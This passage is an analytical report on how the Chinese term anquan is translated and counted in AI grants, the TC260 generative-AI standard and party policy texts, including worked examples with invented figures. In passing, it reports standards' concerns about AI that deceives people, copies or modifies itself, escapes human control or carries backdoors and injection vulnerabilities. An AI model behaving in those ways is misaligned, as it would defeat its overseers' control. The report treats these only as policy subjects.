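If 15 of the 45 system protection grants study adversarial inputs and the analyst's rule admits them, the true total rises by 30 percent to 65, even though the grants themselves are the same. Precision rises to 0.35 and recall to 35 ÷ 65, or about 0.54. This assumes that no unlabeled grants study adversarial inputs, which a real count would have to check.

A label count can also match the true total by accident. If precision and recall were both 0.4, the two numbers would be equal, even though 60 of the 100 labeled grants would be on other subjects.

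The formula also works on a subject count, since a computer model's decisions are a kind of label. With ETO's rates, China's 6,772 articles become about 6,200 and the American 11,829 about 10,800. This correction is too simple to rely on. ETO measured the rates on articles it had selected partly because they might concern AI safety. Only about 2 percent of all AI research concerns safety, so across the whole field the model has many more chances to wrongly include an article, and its precision is probably lower. ETO also gives no separate rates for China. If precision were 60 percent for Chinese articles (an invented figure) and recall stayed the same, China's total would fall to about 5,100, while the American total would stay at about 10,800.

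Recall is usually harder to estimate than precision. An analyst can find precision by reading all 100 labeled grants, but finding recall also requires searching the grants without the label. Suppose the analyst reads a random 200 of the 2,000 unlabeled AI grants and finds three on accident prevention. The best estimate for all 2,000 is 30, but with so few hits, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 86. Adding the 20 labeled grants that are on accident prevention gives a total of about 26 to 106, so the label count of 100 could be nearly four times too high or slightly too low.

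### The same example in money

Grants vary greatly in size. NSFC's planned grants for explainable AI, for instance, ranged from 400,000 to 12 million yuan. The next table uses invented sizes for the grants in the example.

| Grants | Number | Average size (million yuan) | Total (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled, accident prevention | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Labeled, system protection: adversarial inputs | 15 | 2 | 30 |
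| Labeled, system protection: other | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Labeled, content control | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Labeled, state protection | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Unlabeled, accident prevention | 30 | 1 | 30 |

Grants with the label total 175 million yuan. The true total, for accident prevention, is 40 million, of which 10 million carries the label. When the analyst counted grants, the labeled total was twice the true total. In money it is more than four times the true total, because the grants for system protection and state protection are larger. Including work on adversarial inputs raises the true total to 70 million yuan, an increase of 75 percent in money and 30 percent in the number of grants.

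Precision and recall also have to be calculated from money, not from the number of grants. Here precision is 10 ÷ 175, or about 0.057, and recall is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, which gives the correct total of 40 million yuan. An analyst who used the precision and recall for the number of grants, 0.2 and 0.4, would get 175 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 87.5 million yuan, more than double the correct total.

### What a careful count should publish

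A careful count should give each grant's title in Chinese characters, with the grant number if there is one. A reader who sees only "AI security" in a table can't tell whether the original was 人工智能安全 or something narrower, such as 网络安全 (cybersecurity). The people who classify the grants should also work from the Chinese text.

The rule should be in writing, with decisions on hard cases. ETO's rule is a good model because it lists what to include and what to exclude. ETO tells its coders to leave an article out if its subject is unclear. An article about something else doesn't qualify just because it includes a brief impact assessment. A rule for Chinese grants would need similar decisions on adversarial inputs, privacy, and alignment projects that may include political content.

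Coders should be able to give each grant several labels. MOST's project on intelligent driving, for instance, could prevent both crashes and hacking, and a coder who has to choose one purpose hides that uncertainty. Because grants with several labels count toward more than one purpose, the totals for the four purposes will add up to more than the whole program. The analyst has to say so and count each grant only once in the overall sum. Dividing each grant's money between purposes would avoid the overlap, but the analyst would usually have to make up the proportions.

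Two people should classify the grants independently and publish how often they agreed. The raw agreement rate can overstate their consistency. If a tenth of the grants belong in the count, two coders who each picked a tenth at random would still agree on 82 percent, nearly all of them grants that both left out. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. ETO's two readers disagreed on about 64 of 256 articles, even with a detailed definition in English. Their 75 percent agreement would be a kappa of 0.5, which is moderate, if chance agreement were 50 percent. Coders of anquan grants should expect at least as much disagreement, and the grants they disagree on are worth listing.

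The count should also have a low and a high total. In the example, the low total is 40 million yuan, which covers only accident prevention, and the high total is 70 million, which also includes adversarial inputs. Grants on which the coders disagree would count only toward the high total. A range of "40 to 70 million yuan, depending on whether adversarial inputs are included" is more useful to a reader than either number alone.

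Ideally, outsiders could check every classification. ETO's *Documentation* for another of its products describes AI safety tags for individual works in OpenAlex, a large open catalog of research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three major machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety, and the accompanying website gives the model's reasoning for each one. Someone could do the same with NSFC's public abstracts at little cost. People who read Chinese would still need to check a sample, because a language model can misread anquan too.

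### Whose definition of safety

One objection to subject counts is that they use a Western definition of safety. Toner and Acharya took their search terms from documents by DeepMind, the American funder Open Philanthropy and three academics. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, adapted its categories from an American's. ETO's staff in Washington wrote their own. If Chinese officials regard politically unacceptable output as a failure of AI safety, a count that leaves out research on preventing it measures how closely Chinese researchers follow an American agenda. Readers may take a low number as a sign that China neglects safety.

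The objection has some merit. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that influential Chinese industry associations set up AI safety and security projects that were mainly about content and data. The three counts would exclude most of that work. The Western definitions also depend on values. ETO includes undesired bias, and deciding which biases are undesirable is partly a political judgment. It is hard to justify counting a filter for racist answers as safety work, but not a filter for answers that offend the Communist Party, without claiming that the first prevents harm and the second doesn't. That is a moral claim, though one many people would make.

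Sorting by subject doesn't require everyone to accept one definition. If an analyst publishes separate totals for accident prevention, system protection, content control and state protection, a reader who considers content control part of AI safety can add it. In the invented example, that raises the total from 40 million to at least 65 million yuan. A label count doesn't allow this, because its total of 175 million yuan can't be broken down by subject. It doesn't avoid foreign definitions either, because once it is reported in English as spending on "AI safety", readers will interpret the phrase in their own way.

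This reply works for a table with several columns, but less well for a single ranking of countries. ETO's 12 percent for China depends on a definition that its American staff wrote, and a different definition could change the ranking. The narrower question of how much China spends on preventing AI accidents is easier to defend. Chinese officials may think it is the wrong question, but they could check the answer against their own records.

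## A standard its authors call "security" and its translators call "safety"

In practice, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it against a list of 31 anquan risks. The list is in 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, a standard that sets basic anquan requirements for generative AI services. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the standard and gives its English title as "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's translators write "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". Readers can check what anquan means here in the standard's full text, which a grant title doesn't provide.

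### Three versions

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other departments issued interim measures on generative AI. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people need an anquan assessment. *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, says the measures left the assessment's process and criteria unclear. TC260 clarified both in a technical document, TC260-003, dated 29 February 2024. SESEC, a European standards office, gives 4 March as the official release date.

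TC260 then turned the document into a national standard, which was issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The two agencies published a draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), on 17 May 2024. The public could comment until 22 July, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The agencies issued the final version, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025, GB/T 45654-2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. China Media Project dates it to March, but the April date is on the standard's cover.

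The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are formally free to ignore. According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, providers have to submit keyword lists and test data when they register a service, so in practice the standard works as a requirement.

### Why CSET writes "safety"

CSET's translators explain their choice in a note attached to all three versions. They use "safety" in most places because the authors mainly discuss "the prevention of accidents or unforeseen problems", and not deliberate abuse or sabotage. The translators therefore distinguish safety from security by intent, as Lin and colleagues also prefer to do.

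The translators don't apply it consistently. In the 2024 draft, the chapter on training data is headed "Training Data Security Requirements", but its sections include "Data Source Safety", "Data Content Security" and "Data Annotation Safety". The difference in wording doesn't reflect a difference in content. Under "Data Source Safety", providers must reject a source if more than 5 percent of its data is "illegal and unhealthy". Under "Data Content Security", they must filter the same kind of material out of the data they keep, and also respect copyright and personal data. In the previous chapter, the translators call this subject "training data content safety".

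CSET's translation of the final standard, dated May 2026, also switches between "safety" and "security". It usually translates 安全风险 as "safety risks". But annotators, who label training data, need 安全风险判定能力, which it translates as the ability to identify "safety and security risks". The introduction mentions two companion standards whose Chinese titles both end in 安全规范, "anquan specifications". CSET calls one "Safety Specifications" and the other, on training data, "Security Specifications". Yet it had published the draft of the training data standard as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, so a reader could easily take the draft and the final version for two different standards.

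TC260's own English is more uniform but no clearer. It translates 安全性数据标注 as "security data annotation", which sounds like labeling data about security. The Chinese definition concerns annotation that improves the anquan of a model's answers, so CSET's "safety data annotation" is easier to understand. TC260 probably chose "security" because its field is cybersecurity. Since May 2024 the standard's full title has begun with 网络安全技术, "cybersecurity technology", and the introduction to the final version describes the dangers of generative AI as new cybersecurity risks.

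Other English writers also use both words. Geopolitechs put "safety" in the headline of its 2024 article and "security" in the text. Concordia AI calls the final version a "security" standard in a newsletter with "safety" in its name.

### Sorting the 31 risks

The appendix divides the risks into five groups: eight under content that violates "core socialist values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two for services with high anquan needs, such as medicine. The eight in the first group are:

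- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system;
- endangering national security and interests or harming the national image;
- inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability;
- promoting terrorism or extremism;
- promoting ethnic hatred;
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography;
- spreading false and harmful information;
- other content that laws and regulations prohibit.

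All eight are content control, although the first three come close to state protection.

| Purpose | Risks | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content control | The eight above; violation of intellectual property; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honor | 12 | 39% |
| Content control or accident prevention | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other traits | 9 | 29% |
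| Accident prevention | Danger to physical or mental health; inaccurate content and unreliable content in high-risk services | 3 | 10% |
| System protection (?) | Disclosure of trade secrets; violation of privacy; misuse of personal information | 3 | 10% |
| State protection | None | 0 | 0% |
| None of the four | Breach of business ethics; monopoly and unfair competition; two catch-all entries for other violations | 4 | 13% |

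The totals depend most on how discrimination is classified. Many researchers, including those at ETO, count undesired bias as a safety problem. But TC260 asks providers to use keywords to look for discriminatory content, as they do for separatism. A keyword list can catch an ethnic slur, but not a model that ranks women's job applications lower. If discrimination counts as accident prevention, accident prevention and content control each account for 12 of the 31 risks, or 39 percent. If it counts as content control, accident prevention accounts for 3 risks, or 10 percent, and content control for 21, or 68 percent.

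Even the low figure for accident prevention is slightly too high, because it includes "unreliable" content, which the appendix describes as having no serious errors but not helping the user. That is often only a defect in quality. The three entries under system protection are doubtful because a model can reveal a secret without anyone attacking it.

These shares weight every risk equally, but TC260's suggested tests do not. A provider should have at least 10,000 keywords, including 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other 14 risks have no keyword minimum. The provider should also write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.

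To pass, a model must give answers free of all 31 risks to at least 90 percent of a random sample of 1,000 or more questions. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions, with only the minimum number on socialist values (400, or 20 percent) and on the three accident risks (60, or 3 percent). A model that failed all the accident questions and no others would score about 97 percent and pass, while one that failed all the socialist values questions and no others would score about 80 percent and fail.

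In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions that it should not answer. It may refuse at most 5 percent of those that it should answer, which include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore has to train the model to recognize which political questions are acceptable, since a model that refused all of them would fail.

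CSET's reason for choosing "safety" therefore needs qualification. The appendix describes what an answer contains, not what caused it. A separatist slogan may appear because the model made a mistake or because a user worked hard to provoke it. Most of the measures, such as filtering data and testing answers, apply in both cases. A few address deliberate misuse by requiring providers to refuse obvious attempts to obtain illegal content and to set rules for suspending users who keep trying.

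The main text supports the translation "safety" more than the appendix does. It requires providers to reduce factual errors, match their safeguards to the risk in medicine and automatic control, and let guardians limit how long children use a service. The translators are also right that sabotage is a minor subject, but the rest isn't all about accidents. CSET's own introduction to the 2024 draft describes the main aim as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, which need not injure anyone.

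"Security" is also misleading, because an English reader will expect a standard about hackers. Geopolitechs describes the February document's emphasis as "content safety (or ideological security)". The words "content" and "ideological" are more informative here than "safety" or "security".

### Attacks, chips and deception

Some clauses do fit "security" in the technical sense, and TC260 changed them between versions.

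| Version | Attacks on the model or service | Supply of chips | Long-term risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document, February 2024 | Monitoring for injection attacks, cross-site scripting and floods of traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Draft standard, May 2024 | Monitoring for injection, backdoor and adversarial attacks and data theft | Yes | No |
| Final standard, April 2025 | Monitoring for injection and adversarial attacks and data theft; regular checks for backdoors | No | No |

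In an injection attack, an attacker hides instructions or code in the input to make the system do what they want. The clauses against such attacks are there to protect the system. The final version is stricter about backdoors. Providers must regularly inspect the model itself for backdoors and, if they find any, repair it by retraining or "unlearning".

The chip clause came closest to protecting the state. Both 2024 versions required providers to assess the supply chain for chips, software and computing power, especially whether supplies could be interrupted. This assessment protects a company from shortages, but it also serves a government worried about foreign export controls. TC260 dropped the clause from the final standard, so the final version has no requirement aimed mainly at protecting the state.

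The passage on long-term risks appeared only in the technical document. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Research on deception and self-copying would count as accident prevention by almost any definition. CSET's translators followed their rule here and used "security risks" for malware and weapons, which involve someone intending harm.

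The passage had little practical effect. It was in chapter 4, but the assessment required of providers covered only chapters 5 to 8. None of the 31 risks mentioned deception, and no test measured it. TC260 dropped the passage from the May draft. Concordia AI notes that the final version also omits it, and concludes that the standards deal with harms from today's models rather than emerging frontier risks.

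### Political control as a part of safety

China Media Project uses the standard to argue that political control is part of what China means by AI safety. Colville writes that no company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the Cyberspace Administration and meeting the agency's standards. Colville therefore disagrees with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who holds that China cares about the same safety risks.

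Colville shows what the political risks mean in practice by citing sample test questions, which one of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write and which were marketed as a supplement. In these questions, advocacy of human rights can threaten state power, academic research or public art can be "terrorism and extremism", and negative foreign opinion of China can endanger national security.

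The sample questions aren't part of the standard, so they are only indirect evidence of how regulators apply it. The order of the list doesn't prove much either, since some group has to come first. The keyword minimums are better evidence for Colville's case, because they are twice as high for each political risk as for each kind of discrimination, and TC260 set none for health or privacy. CSET reads the companion standard on training data similarly. According to CSET's introduction, "safety and security" there includes physically protecting people and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Party rule.

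Colville concedes that some of the risks match international standards, which could support the convergence view. Of the 31 risks, 23 are outside the group on socialist values. Many companies elsewhere would pay for work that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice or revealing someone's phone number, and would call it safety or privacy. The socialist values group itself includes promotion of terrorism and violence, which companies in many countries also try to keep out of their products.

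The defender could add that TC260 also considers severe risks. The February document mentioned them, and TC260's separate risk framework discussed them again. Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyze the framework's second version, from September 2025, and find that the Party's focus on content continues alongside new attention to loss of control. Concordia AI reported on a third version in September 2026.

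For this standard, the reply succeeds on bias, privacy and health but fails on severe risks, because TC260 removed the only passage about them. The same committee uses anquan for loss of control in its frameworks, but these don't change what a chatbot has to pass before its release. Colville is right that a company can't meet China's anquan requirements without controlling political content, but this doesn't show that Chinese researchers who use the same word for their work on deception have political control in mind.

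### A grant for compliance

Suppose a city government gives a company 2 million yuan for "Compliance technology for generative AI anquan requirements" (an invented title). The company may use the money to build a keyword list (content control), check its model for backdoors (system protection), or try to reduce errors in medical answers (accident prevention). It will most likely do several of these, because a service has to meet the whole standard.

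Dividing the money according to the standard gives a result that depends heavily on what the analyst counts. In the next table, discrimination is classed as content control in the low figures and as accident prevention in the high figures.

| Basis for dividing the grant | Accident prevention, low | Accident prevention, high |
|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 3 of 31, or 190,000 yuan | 12 of 31, or 770,000 yuan |
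| Minimum test questions for each risk | 60 of 1,130, or 110,000 yuan | 510 of 1,130, or 900,000 yuan |
| Minimum keywords for each risk | 0 of 2,500, or nothing | 900 of 2,500, or 720,000 yuan |

These figures don't estimate what the company would spend. Adding a keyword takes little work, while making medical answers more accurate may take months. The table also leaves out all requirements that aren't tied to the 31 risks, such as backdoor checks and backups.

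A better method is to ask for the project's list of tasks and label each one. If the list isn't public, the grant belongs in the high total for accident prevention but not the low one. Translating the title as "AI safety compliance" doesn't justify moving the grant, even though CSET's translation would support that wording.

The analyst also needs to know which standard and version the grant refers to. A company working from the technical document in 2024 could have spent part of the grant assessing its chip supply, but GB/T 45654-2025 no longer includes that assessment. Concordia AI reports a larger change in the companion standard on annotation. The draft required 30 percent of a provider's annotations to be for anquan, and the final version requires 3 percent, with at least 200 examples for each risk. Two grants for "anquan annotation" made a year apart could therefore pay for very different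 amounts of work. Outsiders may have trouble checking the details, because CSET (2025) had found no public full text of the final annotation standard by December 2025, eight months after it was issued.

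## The party formula "safe, reliable and controllable" and national security

China's leaders say that AI should be 安全、可靠、可控, a stock phrase that translators usually render as "safe, reliable and controllable". A ministry can put the phrase in a program guide without deciding what anquan means, and the other two words do little to clarify it. "Reliable" can describe a model that seldom makes mistakes or a chip supplier that keeps delivering. "Controllable" may mean that people can stop an AI system, or that China can run its AI industry without foreign technology.

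### Sheehan's reading

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argues that for years Party leaders who used the phrase were thinking more about national security and sovereign control than about the technical safety of AI systems. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, infers this from context but doesn't quote examples.

Some uses of the formula do concern protection of the state. In an October 2018 speech on AI to the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, Xi Jinping called for protecting the people's interests and national security and, in the same sentence, for making AI 安全、可靠、可控. An official study guide from 2024 has an even clearer case. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translates parts of it in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, which reports progress in raising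 the 自主可控和安全可靠水平 of Chinese industry, or its "independent controllability, security, and reliability". This phrase contains all three words of the formula and refers to production chains for goods such as chips, machine tools and basic software, which China fears other countries could cut off.

Sheehan's first evidence that the meaning was changing comes from scientists. Wen Gao, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that a self-improving AI would by default end in catastrophe. In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined foreign colleagues in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Party leaders may have heard these views, but that doesn't establish what they meant by anquan. Sheehan gives the scientists' views some weight because academics influence policy more in China than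 in the United States.

The official texts are better evidence, but there are fewer of them. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand in October 2023. Control in these texts means human control of machines, which is close to accident prevention. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, but Sheehan gives this little weight. The declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had another reason to sign because they feared exclusion from international talks.

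### The Third Plenum clause

The most authoritative text on Sheehan's list is the decision of the Party Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. It includes the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", while Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) has "AI security supervision system". Concordia AI points out that official translators chose "safety" here, though they had used "security" in some earlier documents.

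The clause ends a paragraph on public emergencies in which anquan appears again and again. The official translators used several English words for it.

| Chinese term | Official English | Typical danger |
|---|---|---|
| 公共安全 | public security | Disasters and other emergencies |
| 安全生产 | workplace safety | Industrial accidents |
| 食品药品安全 | food and drug safety | Contaminated or fake products |
| 生物安全 | biosafety and biosecurity | Laboratory leaks, epidemics, deliberate release |
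| 网络安全 | cybersecurity | Attacks on networks |
| 人工智能安全 | the safety of artificial intelligence | Not stated |

The translators printed both English words for biology and could have done the same for AI, so they probably chose "safety" deliberately. However, officials have to carry out the Chinese clause rather than its translation.

Sheehan concludes from the neighboring items that the Party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. Sheehan is also confident that the clause isn't about chatbot output, because the Central Committee dealt with generated content in a separate section. Bloomberg's summary likewise has a separate item on managing generative AI.

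The whole paragraph, however, belongs to a chapter on modernizing the national security system. The next paragraph covers Party-led neighborhood governance, public complaints and organized crime. Concordia AI therefore describes AI anquan in the decision as both a national security and a public safety concern. The chapter heading could support reading the clause as state protection, but it also covers food poisoning and factory explosions. The items next to the clause are better evidence, and they favor accident prevention, though system protection is a real possibility because cybersecurity comes just before.

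We can't tell from the placement which AI risks the Party meant or what oversight it wanted, because an emergency system can limit the damage from a rogue AI agent, a cyberattack or an ordinary software failure. The Party's later explanations differed. According to Sheehan, an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but no extreme risks. An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for "frontier safety technology" and for making general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI adds in *AI Policy in China* that official study material refers favorably to European AI legislation and the international safety summits. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that by early 2025 AI anquan had also entered government plans for public safety and emergencies, which fits Sheehan's interpretation.

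### Comprehensive national security

The chapter heading is so broad because of a doctrine Xi introduced in 2014, 总体国家安全观, which treats threats to the economy, the environment, technology and the Party's rule as parts of one problem. Writers in English call it "comprehensive national security", while official translators prefer "a holistic approach to national security".

In May 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper that doesn't treat the parts of national security equally. Its chapter on doctrine makes the people's security the purpose but puts political security first (把政治安全摆在首位). In the chapter on practical work, the first of five tasks is to maintain the Party's ruling position and the socialist system, and the last is to keep emerging fields 安全可靠 ("anquan and reliable"), two of the three words in the AI formula. Officials had linked AI to political security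 before. The *Taipei Times* (2023) reported that a meeting under Xi called in one sentence for protecting political security and improving the "security governance" of internet data and AI.

Under this doctrine, the label "national security" doesn't rule out accident prevention. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a Party-run journal in February 2025 that China should put existential risk from AI on its national security agenda. A grant for that purpose could carry the label and fund research on keeping AI under human control.

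### Official wording in 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* explains that an outside expert leads a discussion at such sessions, which can signal the leadership's priorities. Xi again called for AI to be 安全、可靠、可控. In 2018 the formula had followed a reference to national security, but this time it followed a call for "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Concordia AI considers this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then.

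The change supports accident prevention, though a monitoring system can also look for attacks. But the Chinese summary of the session also uses 可控 in another sense. Xi wanted AI chips and basic software to be 自主可控, "independent and controllable", meaning free of reliance on foreign suppliers. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* likewise introduces the speech mainly as a call for superiority in AI and better domestic chips, and treats risks as a further subject. Elsewhere in the speech, Xi used anquan in a milder set of three terms, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates as "beneficial, safe and fair".

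Ten days earlier Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had used the same formula in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. The essay covers terrorism, espionage and Taiwan. In its paragraph on technology, Chen accuses advanced nations of maliciously blocking countries that are trying to catch up, and warns that AI could change the global balance of power and the way societies are governed. Most of this suggests the formula is about protecting the state. Concordia AI nevertheless thinks it suggests concern about losing control of AI. The wording is weak evidence of that, since Party leaders had used the same words for years in Sheehan's sovereign sense. In the same newsletter, Concordia AI translates *anquan* as "safe" for Xi and "safe/secure" for Chen.

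Chen's ministry doesn't always use *anquan* to mean state protection either. Lan (2025), in *Fact Check*, describes a ministry warning about data poisoning, a system protection problem in which attackers corrupt the material developers use to train a model.

The legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The article supports AI research and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and 安全监管 ("anquan oversight"), a term that also appears in the Third Plenum clause. It also encourages the use of AI to defend networks, which matches the focus on system protection that the law's name suggests. But its passage on risks doesn't specify attackers, accidents or content, so it fits at least three of the four purposes.

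In the same month the Party adopted its proposals for the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* has a sentence on AI governance that mentions laws, application norms and ethical guidelines, but not anquan. That sentence follows a passage on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't support any of the four purposes in particular. The national security chapter of the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) lists AI with data, biology, nuclear technology and space as emerging fields in which China needs greater national security capacity, a goal that is, at least on its face, state protection.

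Chinese diplomats' use of "controllable" is easier to interpret. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a vice foreign minister asked the UN Security Council in the autumn of 2025 for "safe, and controllable AI, kept under human control at all times". The minister also warned about autonomous weapons and terrorists. The speech therefore covered both accidents, which human control helps prevent, and misuse by terrorists.

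Xi was more explicit in a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American organization that wants international limits on AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies also noticed the words, and in DigiChina's *Forum* identifies them as Xi's first known reference to 失控, "loss of control", as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati contrasts this term with the older word 可控, which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

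The speech is the strongest evidence in this period that accident prevention has become part of the official meaning. It doesn't show that Xi shares many AI safety researchers' concern about a powerful system with the wrong goals, and Arcesati doubts that other policy signals do either. Xi also spoke of preventing abuse and malicious use. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) lists openness and innovation, not risk, as the first of his four points.

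After the Trump-Xi summit in September 2026, the two governments used different names for their new AI talks. The American name was "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the *Express Tribune*'s *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither name contains "safety" or "security". The American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. It supports accident prevention if an incident means a system that has escaped control, and system protection if it means a hack. In July, before the summit, Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) had recommended "AI safety in parallel", a phrase that would also need careful translation into Chinese.

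### Regime security and loss of control

China Media Project holds that the Chinese idea of AI safety differs fundamentally from the usual Western one, and names Sheehan among the analysts it disagrees with. Official texts solidly support this view. Political security comes first in the national security doctrine, Party leaders have mentioned it together with AI, and a company can't release a chatbot without meeting political content rules. Supporters of this view can also explain the new language about loss of control. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests in DigiChina's forum that, as Chinese models approach the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Talking about loss of control requires little of China and may win it influence over international rules.

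That explanation fits speeches abroad better than technical documents at home. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260's risk framework of September 2025 has an appendix on trustworthy AI in which loss of control comes first. The committee wants people to make the final decision at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures would not remove political criticism from a chatbot's answers. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had also drawn attention to loss of control.

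CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* complicates the regime-security view. At a Politburo session on online control in November 2025, Xi seemed to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. If so, fear that AI will undermine censorship is a poor explanation for officials' growing attention to AI risks.

The two positions are largely compatible. The Party can put its own survival first and still worry about an AI system that nobody can stop, partly because such a system would threaten the Party too. As of 2026, there is good evidence that officials sometimes mean accidents and loss of control when they say AI anquan. The evidence on how often they mean this is much weaker, and the speeches and plans contain no budget for this kind of anquan.

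### Reading the formula in a program guide

The formula has been used to mean both safety and security, so its appearance in a grant program should not by itself count as evidence of either. The words around it are more useful for telling which is meant.

| Wording near the formula | Purpose it supports |
|---|---|
| 失控 (loss of control), human takeover, failures without an attacker | Accident prevention |
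| Data poisoning, stolen models, intrusions | System protection |
| Illegal or harmful output, "core socialist values" | Content control |
| 自主可控 (independent and controllable), domestic chips, 政治安全 (political security) | State protection |
| 监测 (monitoring), 预警 (early warning), 应急 (emergency response) | Accident prevention or system protection, depending on what the system monitors |

The results a grant requires are better evidence of its purpose than its vocabulary, because an applicant can add 失控 (loss of control) to an introduction as easily as the formula. For example, under NSFC's 2024 topic on "intrinsic security and controllability" in AI models, a grant funds accident prevention if the team must show that a model stops when told to, even in situations absent from its training. It funds system protection if the team must find hidden backdoors, and state protection if the team must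 make the model run on Chinese chips. If the required results are not listed, the grant counts only toward the high total for accident prevention.

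## One institute's reports under different English names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has written about AI anquan (安全) since 2018. English readers have seen three translations of the word in this work. DigiChina, a Stanford University translation project, used "security". CAICT itself used "safety" for a set of tests. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, uses "safety/security".

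| Document | Chinese title or name | English name |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2018 | 人工智能安全白皮书 | AI Security White Paper (DigiChina) |
| Tests of AI models, from April 2024 | 大模型安全基准测试 | AI Safety Benchmark (CAICT) |
| Report for 2025, dated January 2026 | 人工智能安全治理研究报告 | AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (Ding) |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think that CAICT had moved from security to safety and then tried to combine them.

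### The white paper: AI as a guard

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) contains long excerpts from the white paper, in which CAICT divides AI anquan into risks, applications and management. The six kinds of risk are to networks, data, algorithms, information, society and the nation. The six applications are uses of AI to protect something else: defending networks, managing data, censoring information, "smart security" (early warning in place of passive defense), controlling financial risk and monitoring public opinion.

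The applications add a meaning that the phrase "AI anquan" doesn't suggest in English, which is the use of AI for protection. In the other meanings, AI is the source of the danger or the thing in danger. A grant for AI anquan in this added sense could pay for software that detects network intruders, or for software that reads social media for officials.

"Security" is a good translation for most of the applications, but it fits the algorithm risks less well, since these include defective models and "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can explain. CAICT also recommends making AI more consistent with human values, which many researchers would now call alignment. DigiChina does use "safety" in places, such as for trial supervision of self-driving cars and service robots, but it uses "security" in the title and throughout for the name of the field.

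### What the benchmark tested

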